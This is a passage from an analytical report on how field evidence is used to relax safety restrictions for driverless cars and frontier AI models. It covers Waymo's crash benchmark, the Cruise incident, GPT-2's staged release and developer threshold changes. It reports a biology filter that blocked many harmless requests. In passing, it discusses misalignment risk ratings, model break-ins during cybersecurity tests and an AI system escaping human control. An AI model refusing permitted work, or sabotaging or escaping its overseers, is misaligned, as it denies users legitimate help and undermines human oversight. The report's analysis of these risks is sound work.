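| Twice the limit | 9% | 0.2% |
| Five times the limit | 0.2% | Less than 0.001% |

The lower standard accepts nearly one in ten parts that fail twice as often as they should, but almost never accepts a very bad part. It also accepts many good parts that a stricter standard would reject. A single failure raises the requirement to about 2.4 billion hours, although some engineers would rather fix the fault and restart the count.

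A failure rate depends on which hours are counted. Kimmerle (2025), in *Failure Rates from Data of Field Returns*, uses hours of lifetime, because car parts age even when the car is parked. A year has 8,760 hours of lifetime, about 22 times the 400 hours of driving. Counting them all makes sense for a connector that corrodes, but would overstate exposure about 22-fold for software that can fail only while it runs. Analog Devices also points out that software failures depend on inputs more than on time, that backup systems can hide them, and that people tolerate glitches without reporting them.

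A part can lose credit for its proven record when the part or its operating environment changes. ISO's (2012) guideline to the standard includes an analysis of changes in its worked example of a proven-in-use argument. IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis of any difference between the old and new operating environments. Analog Devices suggests looking at the temperature range, clock speed, power supply and spread of inputs. A chip with a perfect record in dashboards may therefore need new evidence before a manufacturer installs it next to an engine.

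Driverless-car software could not qualify. Waymo's fleet, the largest in America, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is under 14 million hours, or about 1% of the ASIL D requirement, and the software changed many times over those miles. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If a car misreads a scene while every component works as designed, a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies. Salako and Muhammad note that a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI components.

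### Earning permission in stages

For whole vehicles, revised rules adopted by California's Department of Motor Vehicles in April 2026 require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the state's utilities commission, which the new rules do not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

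Fifty thousand test miles provide very little evidence about how often a car will have a serious crash. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's estimate. A car with the same crash rate would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The test miles can expose faults that occur every few thousand miles, but evidence about rarer ones has to come from the safety case.

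The stages make more sense as a way to limit exposure while evidence accumulates, and they work only if the regulator can also tighten the limits again. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new powers to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in certain weather. Before that, the obvious sanction was to suspend the company's permit. A regulator with only that option may hesitate to use it over a problem confined to one kind of road.

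### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars and human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash, through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
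| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

These counts include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. Intersections account for nearly half of the difference in injury crashes, where Waymo cars had 15 and 404 were expected. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

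The result has held as the fleet has grown. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that through 96 million miles, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes, 79% fewer than the expected 159. Subtracting those figures from the latest ones leaves about 46 crashes in the next 175 million miles, compared with roughly 280 expected. If Waymo's method stayed much the same, the newer miles were at least as safe as the older ones. This comparison matters because Waymo pools data from all its software versions, so a good early record could hide a bad recent one in the total.

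Raw crash counts can make a fleet look less safe even as its crash rate falls. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

### Building a human benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimate the expected number of human crashes from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that reports on its own cars measures the second rate, so the benchmark has to use it too.

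Next, they correct for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Finally, they give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

Each step can affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmarks differ. The human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86.

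Critics also object that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so beating that average does not show that Waymo beats a sober taxi driver in a new car. Waymo says no public data exist for a comparison with taxis. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than for all cars and 90% fewer than for recent models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo's miles also exclude snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day.

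Empty cars also make the injury record harder to interpret, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. But airbags still deploy in empty cars, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

An outside comparison found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, a 68% lower rate for Waymo (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) described Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims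 Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

Still, the benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers, and none of these objections suggests an error close to that size. Chance does not explain the gap either, since random variation in 183 crashes would only move the 82% to between about 79% and 85%. A regulator who rated Waymo's risk of ordinary injury crashes on city streets as equal to a human driver's should lower that rating. The evidence comes from many crashes of this kind on these roads, so it does not depend on interpreting an absence of reported crashes.

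### What the data show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate.

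The record could be worse than that, because Waymo does not say how many of the roughly three crashes in its category for serious injury or death were fatal. If all three were, the upper limit would be about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The category may also be missing some crashes, since Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

The better evidence on deaths is indirect. Many collisions that seriously injure people could have killed them, so a 95% fall in crashes that cause serious injury or death makes a fall in deaths likely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those simulations cover only crashes that humans caused, so they cannot include a fatal mistake that only a driverless car would make.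 Such a mistake might first appear on a type of road that the city data don't cover.

### Losing the freeways, keeping the streets

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind it. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that no collision occurred.

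These incidents would add nothing to a count of crashes, but the DMV reasonably treated them as near misses. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones before, and the company had already made corrections and accepted restrictions, so a further incursion was evidence that the corrections had not worked. NASA's managers, by contrast, had taken seals that eroded without failing as evidence of safety.

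The 271 million miles were no defence, because the published comparison does not cover freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Freeway crashes also happen at higher speeds, so a low injury rate on city streets is little evidence of how much harm a car could do by entering a closed lane at 60 miles per hour.

Waymo then paused all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars could still carry passengers on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix. A recall requires the manufacturer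 to fix a particular defect, but not necessarily to take every car off the road.

Waymo presents its street record as support for its internal process for deciding when software is ready, and expects that process to give similar results in new areas. It presumably used the same process to approve freeway driving, so two halts in one year are a reason to trust the process less the next time Waymo enters an unfamiliar setting, even if its street record stays excellent.

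### One crash and an incomplete account

In October 2023, the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, although Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Three weeks earlier, in San Francisco, a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

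The crash alone is weak evidence of Cruise's overall rate, because by Waymo's benchmark human drivers would average about one crash with a serious injury or death over 5 million miles. The second movement was more informative because it revealed a specific fault in the car, which did not recognise that a person was underneath it. Any similar collision could have had the same result, however rare such collisions were.

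The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

Regulators relied on Cruise to report its own crashes. After the company left the worst part of one crash out of its report, they had reason to doubt that its other reports were complete, which made its 5 million miles weaker evidence of safety.

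### When the reporting rules change

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. In June 2025, NHTSA amended the order and, among other changes, dropped the requirement to report minor crashes without injuries when the company expects no more than $1,000 of property damage. Fewer crashes can therefore appear in the federal data after that date even if the cars drive as before.

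The effect could be large, because many reported crashes are trivial. Among Waymo's reported crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed neither vehicle's speed by more than one mile per hour. If the new threshold excluded all of them, Waymo's count for this category would fall by 41% with no improvement in safety. The true effect is probably smaller, since even a slow scrape can cost more than $1,000 to repair.

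The amended form left out the postcode of each crash until NHTSA restored it in September 2025. Researchers who wanted to match crashes from those months to neighbourhoods had to get the locations elsewhere.

California's 2026 rules, by contrast, require more collision reports, so state counts could rise while federal ones fall. They also require data on miles travelled, which will make collision rates easier to calculate.

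An assessor can avoid most of this problem by comparing only outcomes that companies had to report under both sets of rules, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Waymo (2025) said in its release notes that it had refocused its public comparison on the most severe outcomes. It also lists which federal data file each update uses, so readers can check whether the definition changed at the same time as a trend.

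### What AI models lack by comparison

A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of the human benchmark. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody knows how often human advisers give dangerous medical advice per thousand conversations, or how often office workers delete the wrong files. Without such rates, a developer can show that its model's incidents are becoming less frequent, but cannot show that they are less frequent than incidents caused by the people it replaces.

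Queries are also a poor measure of exposure to risk compared with miles. Two miles on the same street carry roughly similar risks, and Waymo's researchers can adjust for differences between streets. A user may ask for a recipe in one query and in another start an agent that works for a day with access to a company's servers. Counting tasks or hours instead helps only if the developer also separates them by what the model could damage.

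Harm is the hardest part of a vehicle safety record to match for an AI system. An injury crash leaves a damaged car, a witness or a hospital record, and an airbag deploys whether or not the company wants to report the crash. Harm from a model's bad advice often leaves no such evidence.

Some narrow uses of AI are more like driving. A company whose engineers and AI agents both change the same software could count service outages per thousand changes, compare the two groups within each part of the system, and follow both for the same period. After enough outages, it could defend a lower estimate of that risk, as Waymo can for injuries on city streets. The comparison would not show whether the same agent might help someone build a weapon, because that risk has no acceptable human rate to compare it with and no series of ordinary accidents to count.

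## How frontier AI developers and governments have lowered restrictions

A company that wants to loosen a restriction on a general-purpose AI model does not have to meet a mileage requirement or follow a reclassification procedure. Developers have loosened restrictions anyway, and governments have begun to impose and lift them. The evidence for these decisions varies widely, and a record without incidents has seldom been a major part of it.

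### GPT-2's release in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in fluent English. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). It first released a version with 124 million parameters, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

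In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

That record was weak evidence about the full model because it came from smaller versions, the largest of which had been public for only 77 days. OpenAI also could not see what people did with a model they had downloaded, and spam is not labelled with the software that produced it. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Suppose the detector also flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote one in 1,000 online reviews. Out of 100,000 reviews, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

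A comparison between versions gave OpenAI a better argument for release. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. Other organisations had also published larger models by then. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

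The staged release gave OpenAI time to gather this evidence, but the company could not take back a version once people had copied it. The decision was still defensible because the worst plausible outcome was a lot of convincing spam. The same evidence would not justify publishing a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. When its classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) detected biology, the product passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic had found in tests that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks, and could give someone planning a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere.

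On 7 August Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks.

Anthropic staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that tell the classifier which content to allow, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. They used the new rules to produce training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally responded to harmful requests and to research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic did not cite an absence of misuse, which would have been weak evidence because the filter was blocking nearly every biology question at the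 time.

Field evidence was more useful for judging how the filter affected legitimate users. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes users whose harmless requests triggered it, sometimes in the middle of a task. Complaints like these show how much benefit people lose when a developer keeps a restriction, but not how dangerous it would be to remove it.

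The 85% drop in fallbacks also doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier stopped 100,000 requests a week, 20 of them harmful, and the new one stops 15,000. If the new classifier still catches all 20, the 85,000 requests it now lets through are harmless and the change doesn't reduce safety. If it misses a tenth of the harmful ones, two get through every week. The number of fallbacks would be almost the same in both cases, so a developer has to measure how often the classifier misses harmful requests. If testers submitted 3,000 varied harmful requests and none got through, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.1%. Anthropic's announcement gives no such figure.

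Anthropic could relax this filter without lowering its estimate of what the model can do. It had started with a wide safety margin, knowing this would block many harmless requests, because otherwise it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. To remove part of that margin, a company needs evidence that the filter has become more precise, which it can get in weeks by testing. Evidence that nobody would misuse an unfiltered model would be much harder to find.

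Anthropic intends to relax the rules for professional researchers based on who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. This is closer to the approach of MagnaSafe, which started with a known group under supervision.

### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

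New field evidence can hardly have justified the models' return, because a withdrawn model is not in use. In 19 days officials could have reviewed logs from before the withdrawal, run new tests, required changes to the safeguards, accepted assurances from the company, or decided that the order had been a mistake. These are very different grounds for confidence, and a customer who knew only that the models were back could not tell which applied.

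The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Some secrecy makes sense if the evidence describes a way to misuse a model. But the FDA publishes a proposed order and takes comments before it moves a type of medical device to a lower class, and it can do that without revealing trade secrets. Unless officials explain at least what kind of evidence led them to lift a restriction, other developers cannot learn what they would have to show, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applies its standard consistently.

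### A higher rating on the same arguments

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which it had called sabotage in February, from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers its models as of 15 July. It cited the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed on 30 July, although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating.

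The Next Web concluded that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence, but the incidents were evidence about how far to trust the arguments. Suppose a company's arguments, if they are sound, put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. If they contain a serious mistake, the chance is 1 in 100. An assessor who is 99% confident in the arguments should estimate the risk as

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

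If unexpected incidents reduce that confidence to 95%, the estimate becomes

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

The risk has tripled, although the assessor still thinks the arguments are very probably right. To bring the risk back down, the company would have to restore confidence in its arguments. A few more months without incidents would help only if a mistake in the arguments would probably have shown up in that time.

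Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across many kinds of task, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It estimates the risk from each by multiplying the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards would fail to prevent. It considers unknown misalignment across many tasks very unlikely, partly because of the continuity argument. It also rates the expected harm from the context-dependent kind as low, but with less confidence.

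Mowshowitz thinks that last conclusion is probably true, but notes that the case for it rests mostly on Anthropic's experience. Experience helps least on this question, because a year of ordinary work may never create the conditions in which such a model would misbehave.

Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. According to The Next Web, the model's 24-minute review mentions that senior people at the company had disagreed about the decision to raise the rating, and criticises one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Such a review may be a useful way to find omissions, but a Claude model's opinion of the evidence about Claude models is not independent.

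The outside check was also limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot search the logs for incidents the company missed.

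### A survey of sixteen staff

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Much of its evidence came from a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. Even if all 16 people had said that the model could not replace a researcher, up to 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed, by the exact form of the rule of three, or up to 18% if only the 15 valid answers are counted. These limits apply only to what staff believe, and staff could be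 wrong however many of them Anthropic asked.

METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to automate it fully. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

METR agreed with the rating anyway, because better evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any important field. A lack of public reports usually deserves little weight, but it deserves more here because many people had access to the model and strong reasons to try, and a company that had automated its research would have found it hard to hide the results for long. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that the model can automate such research, and thinks that if it can, there is an 80% chance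 that a success would be public by now. The lack of reports then lowers the 10% to about 2.2%.

The 80% is open to dispute, since the organisations most likely to succeed include AI developers and military laboratories, which have reasons to keep quiet. At 50% the probability falls only to 5.3%. The silence is also evidence about the abilities of only one model, so it stops applying as soon as the company trains a better one. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

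### Changing the threshold

Safety policies usually name a threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a weapon, and require stronger precautions once a model crosses it. A developer can therefore avoid a precaution by rewriting the threshold, without any new evidence about the model. Several changes to Anthropic's policy had or could have had this effect. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit.

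| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Comprehensive assessments at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent rounds of testing left too little time for thorough ones |
| May 2025 | The security standard for dangerous models no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and mass misuse is more likely through a jailbreak |
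| February 2026 | One threshold for AI research replaces two, and the company drops its commitment to pause if it cannot keep risk acceptable | Some precautions make sense only if competitors take them too |
| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, where it used to be enough to "significantly help" | The new wording follows the threat more closely |
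| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research excludes AI contributions that only offset a slowdown from other causes | The threshold is for runaway self-improvement |

The reasons are plausible, and none depends on a record of safe use. The timing is more troubling. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard eight days before it activated that standard for Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two research thresholds, doing the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, its new policy no longer included that threshold.

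Anthropic had already published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 by then, so it was not simply avoiding the work. Williams and Freund also write that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could oblige it to take very expensive precautions or even pause. A policy with lighter consequences for declaring a crossing may produce more honest assessments, but it then relies on someone acting on them.

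In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to relevant threat actors but did not meet its reworded novel-weapons threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding could have meant that the models had crossed it. Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the company will now look only at that route to a weapon. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as dangerous if it is clearly risky but technically below the threshold. He thinks their release decisions have been good so far, but this is a judgment about the people in charge and gives outsiders no criterion to check in advance.

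Anthropic measures AI progress by multiplying the growth in computing power by the improvement in efficiency. If both triple in a year, progress is ninefold. Twice that rate would be 81-fold, the equivalent of two ninefold years in one. Suppose obstacles would have cut progress to threefold, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been without them, but the overall pace is unchanged, so under the July wording the company has not crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic argues that a constant pace gives no particular reason to expect an explosive one. But if the obstacles then disappeared, progress could jump to 81-fold because the tools would already be in place.

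A company may still reach a threshold after rewriting it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. This time METR had extensive access to non-public data. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

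### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some developers have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly.

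Anthropic's policy contained such a clause from October 2024 until February 2026. The company reasoned that if another developer had already created a serious risk, its own contribution to that risk would be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Under that clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a competitor's system exists and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allows lower security levels if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

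Part of the reasoning is sound. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a weapon, a filter on an equally capable model prevents less harm than it used to, while its drawbacks stay the same. Williams and colleagues add that companies may fear losing business to less careful rivals, although none of the frameworks lists this as a reason.

Their main objection is that a company would struggle to establish the facts. Developers already find it hard to tell whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and they know much less about a rival's model or any safeguards not visible from outside. A company is also likely to err in its own favour, because it benefits from overestimating the rival's abilities or underestimating the rival's precautions.

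When a developer matches a rival's lower safety standard, the effect on total risk depends on the type of harm. For accidents, such as dangerous medical advice, the risk grows with the number of users. If the rival has 10 million users and the developer has 90 million, ten times as many people end up using a poorly protected model. For misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by combining the two. For loss of human control, if each of two systems has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, nearly double the chance with one system.

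Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten successive decisions each raise the total risk by 10%, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high, although each company could call its own contribution minor. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but does not stop it, because companies still compare themselves with the least careful one. Williams and colleagues point out that no aviation company could expect a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

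A competitor's behaviour is not field evidence about the safety of a developer's own model. A developer that relies on a clause letting it loosen restrictions because of a competitor concedes that the danger is real and argues only that its own restraint would achieve little. It should therefore keep its risk rating unchanged or raise it.

Anthropic has since replaced its clause with promises to do more in certain conditions. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similarly capable models can make such arguments, it will match their precautions. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with demanding commitments that it could relax if rivals did not follow, but now starts with more modest ones and will add to them if rivals do. Comparisons with competitors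 can still help to justify a release. If they play a major role, the risk report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause when no rule requires it, and Anthropic did so on 30 November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can end it at its own discretion.

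### Written conditions for relaxing a rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current in December, contains no test for lowering a risk rating on field evidence. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to keep its protections at least as robust over time. For other risks, it may change the safeguards described in a risk report if it reports noteworthy changes and makes a strong attempt to avoid a significant, lasting rise in risk. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

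European law is more specific about who may ask for a relaxation and on what grounds. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Under Article 52, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after any refusal, but must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

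The Commission has to judge a request to remove a model's designation by criteria that do not include a clean record. The criteria cover the model's size, training data, computing power, abilities, inputs and outputs, and number of users. Having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as a sign of high impact. Wide use therefore makes a model's record more informative, but it also strengthens the case for keeping the model designated. This makes some sense because the category is about how much harm a model could do, and a year without incidents reveals little about that.

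Field evidence has a formal role under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, which governs changes to the list of high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. The Commission can add a use if it is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. It must consider how widely people use such systems and what harm they have already caused, including harm described in reports to national authorities. An absence of reports would be weak evidence that hiring software is low-risk, because rejected applicants may never learn why it ranked them low.

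The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to putting the continuity argument in writing. A developer can skip independent external evaluation for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests of ability, apart from negligible differences, and have no other known difference that would be likely to raise the risk.

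These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's argument from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which allowed for some increase in ability. Most new flagship models would fail them, since developers release such models for their greater abilities. The requirements for the reference model are weaker. It must either have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. In both cases, the developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore become the standard for safety partly because nobody has found a serious problem with it, and the developer does not have to show how hard anyone looked.

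| Rule | What it can relax | Main conditions | Role of field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Safeguards described in a risk report | Report noteworthy changes and try to avoid a significant rise in risk | No test specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards, after a competitor's release | No meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and stronger safeguards than the competitor's | Concerns the competitor's system |
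| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels | A changed understanding of the risk, for example because similar public models have weaker security | Could contribute, but no test specified |
| AI Act, Article 52 | Designation as a systemic risk | New and detailed reasons, at least six months after the decision | Not among the listed criteria, except for the number of users |
| AI Act, Article 7 | Listing as a high-risk use | No significant risk, and no loss of overall protection | Past harm and reports of it count |
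| Code of Practice, July 2025 | External evaluation of a similar model | No higher scores and no known difference that raises the risk | Grounds for concern rule out a reference model |

None of these rules specifies how much use a clean record must cover, or how likely it must be that an incident would have been recorded. A developer could satisfy the Code even with a reference model that had few users and almost no monitoring.

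The Code sets a deadline for undoing a relaxation, but the deadline is long for a product whose use is growing fast. If a reference model loses its status, for example because serious risks come to light, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out the full assessment it skipped.
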